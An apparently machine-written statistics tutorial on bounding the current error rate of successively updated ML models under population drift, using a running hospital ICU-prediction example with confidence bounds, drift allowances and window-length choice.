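# Estimating the risk of successive deployed model versions from recent data when the population shifts

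## What is the deployed risk of a sequence of model versions?

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that turns an input, such as a patient's readings or a card payment, into a prediction. Developers usually replace a model eventually, either by refitting it on newer data or by redesigning it. The population that the model serves also changes. The people responsible for the system want to know how often the current version is wrong on current cases, and how often the whole series of versions has been wrong over time. Both error rates are called deployed risk.

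### The deployment cycle

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes such a system as repeating the same cycle over a fixed series of periods. Each cycle has the following steps, with data collection split into two.

1. The developer proposes a version and freezes it. Any later change, even a refit on one more week of data, makes a new version.
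2. An approval rule, applied to the outcomes known so far, settles which version runs. The version in use is the incumbent; a version proposed to replace it is a candidate.
3. New cases arrive, and the running version makes a prediction for each.
4. The true outcomes become known. Inputs from actual use together with their true outcomes are the monitoring data. The developer may use them to build the next version, and the cycle starts again.

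The decision in step 2 always uses outcomes that are at least one period old. For example, the rule for week 10 can use outcomes only up to week 9. The turns of the cycle are also not independent repeats of one experiment, because Feng lets the developer react to past results and the population react to the model. Doctors who come to trust or distrust a prediction treat patients differently, which changes the next week's cases.

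The example throughout is a hospital whose model predicts, at admission, whether a patient will need intensive care within a day. The period is one week.

### Loss and risk

A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the true outcome. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a version is its expected loss on a stated population, so with the 0-or-1 loss the risk is the error rate. Write $P_t$ for the population of period $t$, meaning the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ from which that period's cases come. The risk of version $f$ in period $t$ is then

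$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_t}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Other losses fit the same definition, for instance the distance between a predicted and an actual rating. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ask only that the loss have a floor and a ceiling. Without a ceiling, a few very costly cases that have not yet turned up could make the true risk as high as one likes.

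Risk depends on both the model version and the population. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained two kinds of model on the same data and tracked both over time. The neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model stayed accurate. We therefore can't infer from data drift alone how the risk of a particular version has changed.

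### How a population drifts

Drift is a change in $P_t$ over time. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, factor the joint distribution into $P_t(X)$, which describes which inputs arrive, and $P_t(Y\mid X)$, which describes how outcomes depend on inputs. Either factor can change alone, or both can change at once.

Suppose the hospital's model errs on 4% of patients under 65 and 14% of patients aged 65 or more, and that 40% of patients are in the older group. Its risk is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% = 8%. If the older share rises to 60% and nothing changes within each group, the risk becomes 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 14% = 10%, because of a change in inputs alone. Suppose instead that the older share stays at 40%, but a new treatment changes which older patients end up in intensive care, and the model's error rate on older patients rises from 14% to 19%. The risk is again 0.6 × 4%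 + 0.4 × 19% = 10%, this time because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

A change in the mix of patients is usually called virtual drift, and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is called real drift. The name "virtual" is misleading here, since that change raised the hospital's risk by two percentage points. Staff can count older patients on the day of admission, but a change in the relation usually comes to light only through outcomes (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026). Not all drift is harmful. If the older share fell to 20%, the risk would fall to 6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore want an alarm only for shifts that raise the risk by more than a set tolerance.

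Drift also differs in timing. The table shows the hospital's risk, in per cent, as the share of older patients moves between 40% and 60% in three ways.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradual | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recurring | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

In sudden drift, the new population replaces the old all at once, as when a pandemic changes what people buy. In gradual drift, the two coexist for a while as the new one supplies a growing share of cases. In recurring drift, an earlier population returns; Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give holiday spending as an example. They also list incremental drift, in which a single population passes through intermediate states, as when fraudsters gradually move from stolen cards to bots.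 Incremental drift could produce the same sequence of risks as gradual drift. For estimating risk, the speed of the drift matters more than its label, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines gradual drift by a maximum allowed difference over a stated period.

*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) would not count the last row of the table as drift, because it reserves the word for unforeseeable change and treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of what is being modelled. The wider sense, which includes foreseeable change, is more useful here because last summer's patients are a poor sample of this winter's even when the change was expected. A hospital that foresees the change may, however, find last winter's records useful.

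### Current risk, window risk and average deployed risk

Three quantities go by the name of "the error rate" of a system in use.

- **Current risk** is the risk of a version on the population of the present period, $R_t(f)$.
- **Window risk** is the average risk of a version over the populations of the most recent $k$ periods, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} R_j(f)$. (With unequal numbers of cases, each period counts in proportion to its cases.)
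- **Average deployed risk** is the average over time of the risk of whichever version was running, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t(f_t)$, where $f_t$ is the version in use in period $t$.

They differ as soon as the version changes during a drift. In the next table, the population shifts steadily, and each version loses half a percentage point a week as a result. Version A runs for four weeks. Version B, which is three points better on the same patients, then replaces it.

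| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of A (%) | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Risk of B (%) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Version running | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |

At the end of week 8, the current risk of B is 8.5%, its window risk over the last four weeks is 7.75%, and the average deployed risk over all eight weeks is 8.25%. All three figures are correct. The current risk is relevant to deciding whether to keep running B next week, and the average deployed risk measures how patients have fared under the hospital's whole policy of updating. The window risk is what four weeks of monitoring data estimate most directly, but it is rarely of interest in itself.

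*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) shows that the gap between an average computed from the window and the current risk is at most the sum of two errors. The first is the distance from the computed average to the window risk, which comes from having finitely many cases. The second is the distance from the window risk to the current risk, which comes from drift. For B the second distance is 0.75 points, and more cases from the same four weeks would not reduce it.

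A window that starts before the changeover also mixes the errors of two versions. The average error over weeks 3 to 8 covers two weeks of A and four of B, so it estimates the risk of neither. The hospital can instead run B on the stored cases from weeks 3 and 4, but if the developer trained B on those cases, B will look better than it is. Feng avoids this bias for versions already in the pool by using only monitoring data collected after the developer proposed them.

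Averages over long periods can hide a bad week. For example, seven weeks at 7% and one at 20% average 8.6%. They also respond slowly when risk rises. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the running risk, which is the average risk of one fixed model since monitoring began, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) adopt the same quantity in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. If the hospital had kept A and the drift had continued, A's current risk would have gone above 12% in week 10, but its running risk would not have done so until week 18.

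### Test scores and frozen models

Before release, a developer usually scores a version on labelled cases kept out of its training. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this score is accurate if later cases come independently from the same distribution. It estimates the risk on the population that supplied the test cases. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 100,000 patients from a year in which 40% were in the older group, and measures a risk of 8.0%. If the older share has since reached 60%, the current risk is 10%, and testing another 100,000 patients from the same year would only make the estimate of that year's risk more precise.

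Forbidding new versions does not solve this problem, because the population keeps changing while the model stays fixed. When Feng wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration required algorithms in medical devices to stay locked after approval, and Feng's experiments show how much worse a locked model can become. One model was trained to predict deaths in a Boston hospital's intensive care units and then locked. Its average hinge loss (a stand-in for the error count that is easier to optimise) rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. The curators of those records had shifted the dates at random within a year to protect patients, which probably blurred some of the change. Another model was trained on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict ratings of one to five stars, and its average error rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15.

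The same thing has happened in live systems. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems that had passed validation for 18 to 24 months, with no changes to the models or their thresholds. One of them, which predicts when inpatients will deteriorate, kept most of its ability to rank patients. The probability that it ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who did not fell only from 0.82 to 0.78. But its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted probabilities are neither too extreme nor too moderate, fell from 1.01 to 0.71. The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with patient demographics, so "population" has to include how staff record patients as well as who the patients are. This was one observational study in one organisation, and it excluded frequently retrained systems, so it cannot show whether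 updating the models would have worked better.

The most quoted figure in this area comes from Vela and colleagues, who found that quality declined with age in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairings, even though they had picked datasets without abrupt changes and models that started out well. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and the same caution applies in other fields. The pairings came from four model types and 32 datasets in four industries, and some models maintained their quality for years. A frozen model may well still perform well, but confirming that requires measuring its performance.

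### The running example

The hospital example uses fixed numbers from here on. Staff establish the true outcome for 200 cases a week. The version in use has erred on 8% of them, or 16 in a typical week. The hospital will not accept a current risk above 12%. The risk of any fixed version rises or falls by at most half a percentage point from one week to the next.

The hospital observed the 8% and chose the 12%. The true risk is still unknown, and a version with a true risk of 10% would make 16 errors or fewer in about one week out of five.

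The half point is an assumption of the kind that Han and colleagues call bounded drift and describe as common in the literature. It is an upper limit on how fast risk changes, not a forecast, since risk climbing at that pace for a year would gain 26 points, far more than anything in Feng's hospital data. Risk can sometimes change faster than the limit allows, as in the sudden two-point jump in the first table. The assumption also doesn't cover changes in risk when one version replaces another, such as the running system's overnight drop from 9.5% to 7.0% in the second table.

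### What a 95% upper confidence bound means

The hospital cannot observe the true risk $R$, so it needs a figure that the risk is unlikely to exceed. An upper confidence bound is a number $U$, computed from data, that is at least $R$ with a stated probability. For a 95% bound, $\Pr(U \ge R) \ge 0.95$. This probability is over the random draw of patients, since a different sample of 200 would have given a different $U$ but left $R$ unchanged.

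The 95% describes how often such bounds cover the risk over many valid applications, so a bound of 11% does not imply a 95% chance that the risk is below 11%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain this for intervals in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, and the same holds for one-sided bounds. Of a thousand valid bounds, about 50 may lie below the risk they were meant to cover, and the bounds themselves don't show which. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* takes the strict view that a confidence limit has no other meaning within the theory. Reading the 95% as the probability for a single bound is a very common mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports it even among people with long experience and substantial education.

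A 95% bound is valid only if the cases are a random sample from the population in question, the recorded outcomes are correct, and the analyst did not choose the result because it looked favorable. If an analyst computes such bounds from ten different windows and reports the lowest, it is no longer a 95% bound.

A bound of 13% does not show that the hospital has broken its 12% limit. It may only mean that 200 cases were too few to rule out a risk above 12%. The 95% guarantee applies to each bound separately, so a hospital that computes a new bound every week for a year should allow for two or three of the 52 being below the true risk.

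A bound applies only to the quantity it was derived for. In the second table, a bound of 8.2% on version B's four-week window risk would be correct, since that risk is 7.75%, but B's current risk of 8.5% would exceed it.

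## How does a window of recent outcomes give an upper bound on risk?

The hospital gets an upper bound on current risk by adding two allowances to the observed error rate. The sampling allowance covers the gap between the observed rate and the window risk, and the drift allowance covers the gap between the window risk and the current risk.

When week $t$ begins, the latest outcomes come from week $t-1$, so a window of $k$ weeks here runs from week $t-k$ to week $t-1$. Write $\hat R$ for the observed error rate on the window's $n$ cases, $\bar R$ for the window risk, $s$ for the sampling allowance and $D$ for the drift allowance. If $\bar R \le \hat R + s$ with probability at least 95%, and if $R_t \le \bar R + D$, then

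$$R_t \le \hat R + s + D$$

with probability at least 95%. The drift allowance uses up none of the 5%, because it rests on an assumption about the population, and the random draw of patients has no effect on whether that assumption is true. With a four-week window the hospital has 800 cases and 64 errors, so $\hat R$ is 8%.

### The sampling allowance

The simplest allowance needs only the number of cases and the range of the loss. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of a paper from 1963, derived it for independent losses with a floor and a ceiling. For losses between 0 and 1, let $u_i$ be the loss on case $i$ and $\mu_i$ its expected value. Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential of the total shortfall $\sum_i(\mu_i-u_i)$, gives for any $\lambda>0$

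$$\Pr(\bar R-\hat R\ge s)\;\le\; e^{-\lambda n s}\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(\mu_i-u_i)}.$$

Independence allows the expectation of the product to be written as a product of expectations. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, whatever the distribution of that loss. Choosing $\lambda=4s$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting this equal to the permitted error probability $\alpha$ gives

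$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

For the hospital, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $s=\sqrt{2.996/1600}$, or 4.3 percentage points. The bound on window risk is 12.3%. Adding the drift allowance of 1.25 points, worked out below, gives a bound on current risk of 13.6%, which is above the hospital's limit of 12%.

Hoeffding's allowance is the same for every observed error rate, because it provides for the most variable losses possible, those of a model that is wrong half the time. A loss of 0 or 1 then has a variance of 0.25. At a risk of 8% the variance is only 0.074, and Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that take advantage of low variance. Empirical Bernstein bounds do so by estimating the variance from the same cases. Maurer (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved their constants, and Han and colleagues use the form

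$$s=\hat v\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat v^2$ is the sample variance of the losses in the window. It holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$, with one $\delta$ for the error in the average and one for the error in the variance, so a 95% bound needs $\delta=0.025$. For the hospital the two terms are 2.8 and 1.5 points. Their sum is 4.3 points, no better than Hoeffding's. (The formula limits errors in both directions, and a version that guards only against underestimating the risk would be slightly smaller.) The advantage appears with rarer errors or more data. If the model had made 8 errors in 800 cases, the allowance would be 2.5 points, and with 8,000 cases at an 8% error rate it would be 1.0 point against Hoeffding's 1.4.

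When the loss is 0 or 1, the hospital can do much better by working with the count of errors itself. If every case had the same risk $p$, the count would follow a binomial distribution. At a risk of 9%, 64 errors or fewer would occur about 18% of the time, and at 10% about 3% of the time. The exact binomial bound is the risk at which this probability falls to 5%. For $x$ errors in $n$ cases it is the value of $p$ that solves

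$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) describes the general method as inverting a test. Here, the bound is the largest risk that a binomial test would not reject. A spreadsheet can compute it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x$. For the hospital, the bound is 9.8% before drift and 11.0% after, both below the limit.

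*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops betting-based bounds, which also adapt to the variance and work for any loss between 0 and 1. To test whether the risk could be 12%, the hospital imagines a gambler who starts with one euro. Before each case, the gambler bets that the model will be right, at odds that would be fair if the risk were exactly 12%. If the risk is 12% or more, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches 20 euros, the hospital rules out 12%. It repeats this test for every other possible risk, and the upper bound is the highest risk it has not ruled out.

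Suppose the hospital decides in advance to place the bets that would be best if the true risk were 8%. Against a risk of 12%, each correct prediction raises the gambler's wealth by 4.5% and each error cuts it by a third. After 736 correct predictions and 64 errors, one euro has become about 870 euros. Against a risk of 10%, it has become less than 7 euros, so the hospital cannot rule out 10%. The highest risk it cannot rule out is about 10.6%. More elaborate strategies need no advance guess because they change the stake as losses come in.

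| Bound | Losses it accepts | Sampling allowance (points) | Bound on window risk (%) | Bound on current risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Any with a floor and a ceiling | 4.3 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Any with a floor and a ceiling | 4.3 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| Betting, stakes fixed in advance | Any with a floor and a ceiling | 2.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| Exact binomial | 0 or 1 only | 1.8 | 9.8 | 11.0 |

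All four bounds are valid, but two are above the hospital's limit and two are below it. The exact binomial bound is the natural choice for an error rate. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) studies bounds that depend only on the number of errors and increase with it. Its results imply that, at the 95% level, no valid bound of this kind can be lower than the exact binomial bound for a count like the hospital's.

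### Cases with different risks

The 800 patients come from four weeks, and the risk may have changed between them. Hoeffding's bound still holds, because its derivation doesn't require the expected losses $\mu_i$ to be equal. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) states the inequality for trials that each have their own probability. The inequality bounds the average of those probabilities, which here is the window risk. The empirical Bernstein bound also holds when the risk differs between weeks.

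The binomial formula does assume a single common risk. Unequal risks, however, make the total number of errors less variable. If case $i$ has risk $r_i$, the variance of the count is

$$n\bar R(1-\bar R)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar R)^2,$$

which is never more than the binomial variance. Mattner and Tasto prove that at the 95% level the exact binomial bound remains valid for the average of unequal risks, with one exception. When all cases but one are errors, the bound has to be slightly higher. Several earlier papers had claimed validity without exception, and Mattner and Tasto trace the mistake to an unclear remark by Hoeffding. The practical cost is negligible. A hospital would need 799 errors in 800 cases to meet the exception, and even if it ignored the problem, its bounds would still hold more than 94.8% of the time.

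Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that the betting method assumes a common mean, and they switch to a form of the empirical Bernstein bound when the risk drifts. The assumption matters because a gambler who happened to raise the stakes in low-risk weeks could grow rich even if the average risk was exactly as claimed. The hospital's gambler instead keeps the same stake from case to case when betting against each possible risk. The expected final wealth is then a product with one factor per case, and for a given average risk that product is largest when all the risks are equal. The figure of 10.6% therefore still holds when the risk drifts, provided that the hospital fixes the number of cases in advance.

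The independence assumption is harder to drop. The model's errors tend to occur together among patients who catch the same infection or whose readings come from the same faulty monitor. In the extreme case where admissions came in pairs and the model was either right about both members or wrong about both, 800 patients would provide only as much information as 400 independent ones. The exact binomial bound on window risk would be 10.6% instead of 9.8%, and the bound on current risk would be just under 12%.

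A milder kind of dependence arises when doctors respond to last week's errors and so change next week's risk. Hoeffding's argument still works if each $\mu_i$ is the expected loss given everything that came before. Mattner and Tasto's theorem assumes the risks are fixed in advance, so it does not cover this case.

### The drift allowance

The hospital assumes that a version's risk changes by at most half a percentage point a week. Last week's risk can therefore differ from this week's by at most 0.5 points, and the risks of the three weeks before that by at most 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 points. Each week supplied 200 cases, so the window risk can differ from the current risk by at most the average of these four numbers, 1.25 points. For a weekly limit $d$ and a window of $k$ equally large weeks,

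$$D=d\cdot\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{k}=\frac{d(k+1)}{2}.$$

Version B in the earlier example had a smaller gap, 0.75 points, at the same rate of drift because its window included the present week. Han and colleagues use a cruder allowance: the largest difference between the present period and any period in the window. In the current example, that would be 2.0 points.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the allowance. It uses a labeled random sample of recent cases to compute an upper bound on "current risk", but its theorem bounds the average loss over the window. Random sampling within the window makes that result valid without any assumption about drift. The result does not cover the present week, whose risk may already be above the limit.

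Feng makes an assumption of a different form. It has two constants, a window length $W$ and a maximum difference $V$. In every period $t$, for every window length $w$ from 1 to $W$, and for every model $g$ in the family $\mathcal G$ from which the developer's versions come,

$$\Big|\,R_t(g)-\frac1w\sum_{j=t-w}^{t-1}R_j(g)\Big|\le V.$$

$V$ is then the drift allowance for any window of up to $W$ periods. Longer windows need a new assumption. Feng leaves $V$ out of the individual bounds and adds it in the proof, which shows that if a version's window bound is at most some threshold, its current risk is at most that threshold plus $V$, unless the bound has failed. With $V$ at 1.25 points, the hospital could equally well require a window bound of at most 10.75%.

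A weekly limit of half a point for every model in the family implies Feng's condition with $W=4$ and $V=1.25$ points, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the risk has been 8.0% for a month and jumps to 9.2% in one week. This breaks the weekly limit but satisfies Feng's condition, since 9.2% is within 1.25 points of all four window averages. A second jump of that size the following week, to 10.4%, would break Feng's condition, because the average of the previous four weeks is then 8.3% and the risk may not exceed 9.55%. During a steady climb, both conditions allow half a point a week. Feng's condition is therefore the weaker assumption, but it leads to the same allowance for a four-week window.

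### Choosing V

Feng assumes a value for $V$ and does not estimate it. In the simulations, $V$ equals the risk of the initial model and $W$ is 3. A hospital that copied this choice would add 8 points for drift and get a bound of 17.8% on current risk.

Past data can suggest a smaller value. The hospital could take one frozen version, compare its error rate in each past week with its average over the preceding one, two, three and four weeks, and note the largest gaps. But with 200 cases a week, most of each gap would be noise. Without drift, the difference between one week's error rate and the average of the four weeks before it has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the largest such difference in a year would typically be around 5 points. The raw maximum would therefore greatly overstate a true $V$ of 1.25. Small gaps would also be weak evidence of little drift, since an observed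 gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of more than 3 points.

Longer blocks of time make slow drift easier to detect. A quarter has 2,600 cases, and the difference between two quarterly error rates has a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points. If the error rate rose steadily by half a point a week, consecutive quarters would differ by 6.5 points, which the hospital would almost certainly notice. Quarterly averages are much less useful for judging sudden jumps, so the hospital would have to rely partly on what it knows about upcoming changes, such as a new treatment protocol or a new records system.

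The size of $V$ also depends on the family of models it must cover. Suppose the share of older patients rises by 5 percentage points. The hospital's model errs on 14% of older patients and 4% of younger ones, so its risk rises by half a percentage point. If a model were wrong about every older patient and right about every younger one, its risk would rise by 5 points. Covering every possible model would make $V$ far too large to be useful, so the family should contain only models that the developer might realistically propose.

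No estimate of $V$ from past data can guarantee Feng's condition, because the condition covers the present week, whose outcomes do not exist yet, and all later weeks. It also covers versions not yet built, and a change that left every past version's risk untouched could still affect the next version's. The hospital can still work out how much drift is compatible with its conclusion. The exact binomial bound on window risk is 2.2 points below the limit, so the conclusion holds as long as the drift over the window is no larger than that. With a four-week window, this corresponds to a limit on weekly drift of about 0.9 points, nearly twice what the hospital assumes.

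### Which cases count for a version

To keep a version's training cases out of its record, Feng counts only cases that arrive after its proposal. In period $t$, the window for a version proposed in period $p$ starts at

$$\max(p,\;t-W),$$

the later of the version's proposal and $W$ periods ago. A version does not have to be in use to build up a record, because staff can run it on each new week's cases and compare its predictions with the outcomes.

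The table follows a version that the developer froze at the start of week 7 and that errs on 8% of cases every week. The hospital uses the exact binomial bound with $W=4$ and its weekly drift limit.

| Present week | Weeks in the window | Cases | Bound on window risk (%) | Drift allowance (points) | Bound on current risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 200 | 11.9 | 0.50 | 12.4 |
| 9 | 7–8 | 400 | 10.6 | 0.75 | 11.3 |
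| 10 | 7–9 | 600 | 10.1 | 1.00 | 11.1 |
| 11 | 7–10 | 800 | 9.8 | 1.25 | 11.0 |

From week 12 on, the window moves forward each week and drops its oldest week. If a single $V$ of 1.25 points replaced the weekly limit, the allowance would be 1.25 points in every row, and the bound for week 8 would be 13.2%. In week 7, the version has no such record, so a bound has to come from other data, such as cases the developer held back from training.

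Feng's rule is strict because the developer in that framework may use the entire history, including the monitoring data. If the hospital can show that the developer had no access to certain older cases, re-scoring them is sound. In Feng's experiment with Yelp reviews, for example, each month's training and monitoring reviews were separate samples. A hospital could likewise withhold a random quarter of its cases from the developer each week. On the day the developer freezes a new version, the hospital could score it on last month's withheld cases.

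The sealed cases must have played no part in fitting the model, setting its alarm threshold or choosing between designs, and a patient with two admissions should not appear in both the sealed and the development data. The stored inputs must be those available at admission, without later corrections. The recorded outcomes must be the ones that would have occurred under the new version, which is doubtful if doctors acted on the old version's predictions. Re-scored cases need the same drift allowance as any others from the same weeks, because they are just as old.

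### Several bounds at once

A hospital that compares five versions needs five bounds. If each holds with probability 95%, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 25%. This follows from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total error probability at or below 5%, the hospital can compute five 99% bounds, each with an error probability of 1%. This is called a Bonferroni correction. It works however the errors depend on one another, so the hospital can use it even though it scores all five versions on the same patients.

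Covering several versions raises the bound moderately. Hoeffding's allowance rises from 4.3 points to 5.4 for five versions and to 6.1 for twenty. For a version with 64 errors in 800 cases, the exact binomial bound at 99% confidence is 10.5%, so the bound on current risk rises from 11.0% to 11.8%, which is still below the limit.

Feng divides the error probability equally among all versions proposed so far, so each version's share shrinks as the pool grows. Han and colleagues apply the union bound to windows of different lengths, so an analyst can look at all of them before choosing one. For example, an analyst who computes bounds from ten windows at 99.5% each can report the lowest with at least 95% confidence.

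The hospital can also use the union bound when it tests on the same sealed cases more than once. Suppose a developer submits one candidate after another until one passes, and learns only that the earlier ones failed. The hospital can then divide the 5% by the number of attempts it will allow. If it also reveals scores or individual errors, the developer can fit later candidates to the sealed cases, and dividing by the number of attempts is no longer enough.

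### Rare harms

Some errors are so serious that the hospital hopes never to see one, for example when the model classes a patient as safe and the patient dies within a day. Suppose no such death occurs in $n$ cases. If the risk of one were $p$, the probability of seeing none would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the exact binomial bound

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. This is the rule of three. With 800 cases the bound is 0.37%, or about 1 in 270. A single death would raise it to about $4.7/n$, or 0.59%. If the hospital wants the bound on deaths and the bound on ordinary errors to hold together with probability 95%, it can compute each at 97.5%, and the rule becomes $3.7/n$.

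The choice of method matters more here than for the overall error rate. With no events in 800 cases, Hoeffding's bound is still 4.3%, and the empirical Bernstein bound is 1.5%. The usual normal approximation gives a bound of zero because the observed variance is zero. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) warns that for rare events, this approximation's actual confidence can be well below the stated level even with very large samples.

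Drift is a greater obstacle for rare harms than for ordinary errors. The general allowance of 1.25 points is more than three times the 0.37% it would be added to, so the hospital needs a separate, much tighter drift limit for deaths of this kind. Without drift, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a death, or fifteen weeks of data, to show that fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 dies this way. Even if the risk changed by at most 1 in 10,000 per week, the drift allowance for fifteen weeks would be 8 in 10,000, which would raise the bound on current risk to 1.8 in 1,000.

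## How long should the window be if the speed of drift is known?

A longer window lowers the sampling allowance and raises the drift allowance, so the bound is lowest at some intermediate length. If the hospital knows how fast risk can change, it can calculate that length before it sees any outcomes.

### The best length

Write $n$ for the number of cases in each period, $w$ for the number of periods in the window, and $D$ for the most that risk can change from one period to the next. ($D$ now means this limit per period, no longer the whole drift allowance.) Sampling allowances shrink roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so they have the form $c/\sqrt{nw}$, where $c$ depends on the method and the confidence level. With the stated probability, the current risk then exceeds the observed error rate by at most

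$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{nw}}+\frac{D(w+1)}{2}.$$

The first term comes from the variance of the estimate and the second from its bias. Adding a little to $w$ lowers the first term at the rate $c/(2\sqrt n\,w^{3/2})$ and raises the second at the rate $D/2$. The sum is smallest where the two rates are equal, at

$$w^*=\left(\frac{c}{D\sqrt n}\right)^{2/3}.$$

At this length the sampling allowance is $Dw^*$, about twice the drift allowance. The total is $\tfrac32\,(c^2D/n)^{1/3}+D/2$. If the formula gives less than one period, the best window is the latest period alone.

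For Hoeffding's bound at 95%, $c=\sqrt{\ln(20)/2}=1.22$. With 200 cases a week and drift of at most half a percentage point a week, the best window is 6.7 weeks. For an error rate near 8%, the normal approximation to the binomial gives $c=1.645\sqrt{0.08\times0.92}=0.45$, and the best window is 3.4 weeks. The table shows the bounds on current risk if the observed error rate is 8% in every window.

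| Window (weeks) | Drift allowance (points) | Hoeffding (%) | Binomial approximation (%) | Exact binomial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 17.2 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 13.6 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 13.3 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
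| 9 | 2.50 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 11.8 |

The approximation is slightly too low to serve as a guaranteed bound, but it is accurate enough for choosing the window length. The exact binomial bound is lowest at four weeks. No window brings Hoeffding's bound below the hospital's 12% limit.

A sharper bound favours a shorter window because extra cases reduce its sampling allowance by less. Going from four weeks to five lowers Hoeffding's sampling allowance by 0.46 points and the exact binomial one by 0.20. The fifth week adds 0.25 points to the drift allowance with either bound, so it is worth including only with Hoeffding's. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) makes the same point about estimating whole distributions. A loose bound on the sampling error does more harm under drift, because it also leads the analyst to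 use too many old cases.

The exact length matters little near the optimum. Leaving aside the small fixed term $D/2$, a window twice the best length raises the total by 14%, and one half the best length raises it by 11%. Extra labels help less when the population drifts. Four times as many cases would halve the sampling allowance in a stable population, but under drift the hospital needs eight times as many cases a week to halve the main term of the total, and its best window is then half as long.

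### The cube-root rate and its history

Theoretical work usually assumes one case per period ($n=1$), in which case the best window is of order $D^{-2/3}$ and the error is of order $D^{1/3}$. If drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times longer and the error is half as large. For a given speed of drift, adding older data cannot reduce the error below a certain level. The hospital's limit of half a point a week is 0.0025 points per case, and the formula gives a window of 683 cases, which is again 3.4 weeks.

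These rates go back to work in the 1990s on learning from slowly changing distributions. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels while the correct rule slowly moves. The input distribution stays fixed, and the labels contain no noise. The learner uses only the most recent examples and picks the function that disagrees with the fewest of them. It can keep its error rate at $\varepsilon$ if the drift per example, $D$, is at most of order $\varepsilon^2/\nu$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $\nu$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the family of functions is. The error therefore grows as $\sqrt{\nu D}$, again apart from a logarithmic factor, which is a square root rather than a cube root.

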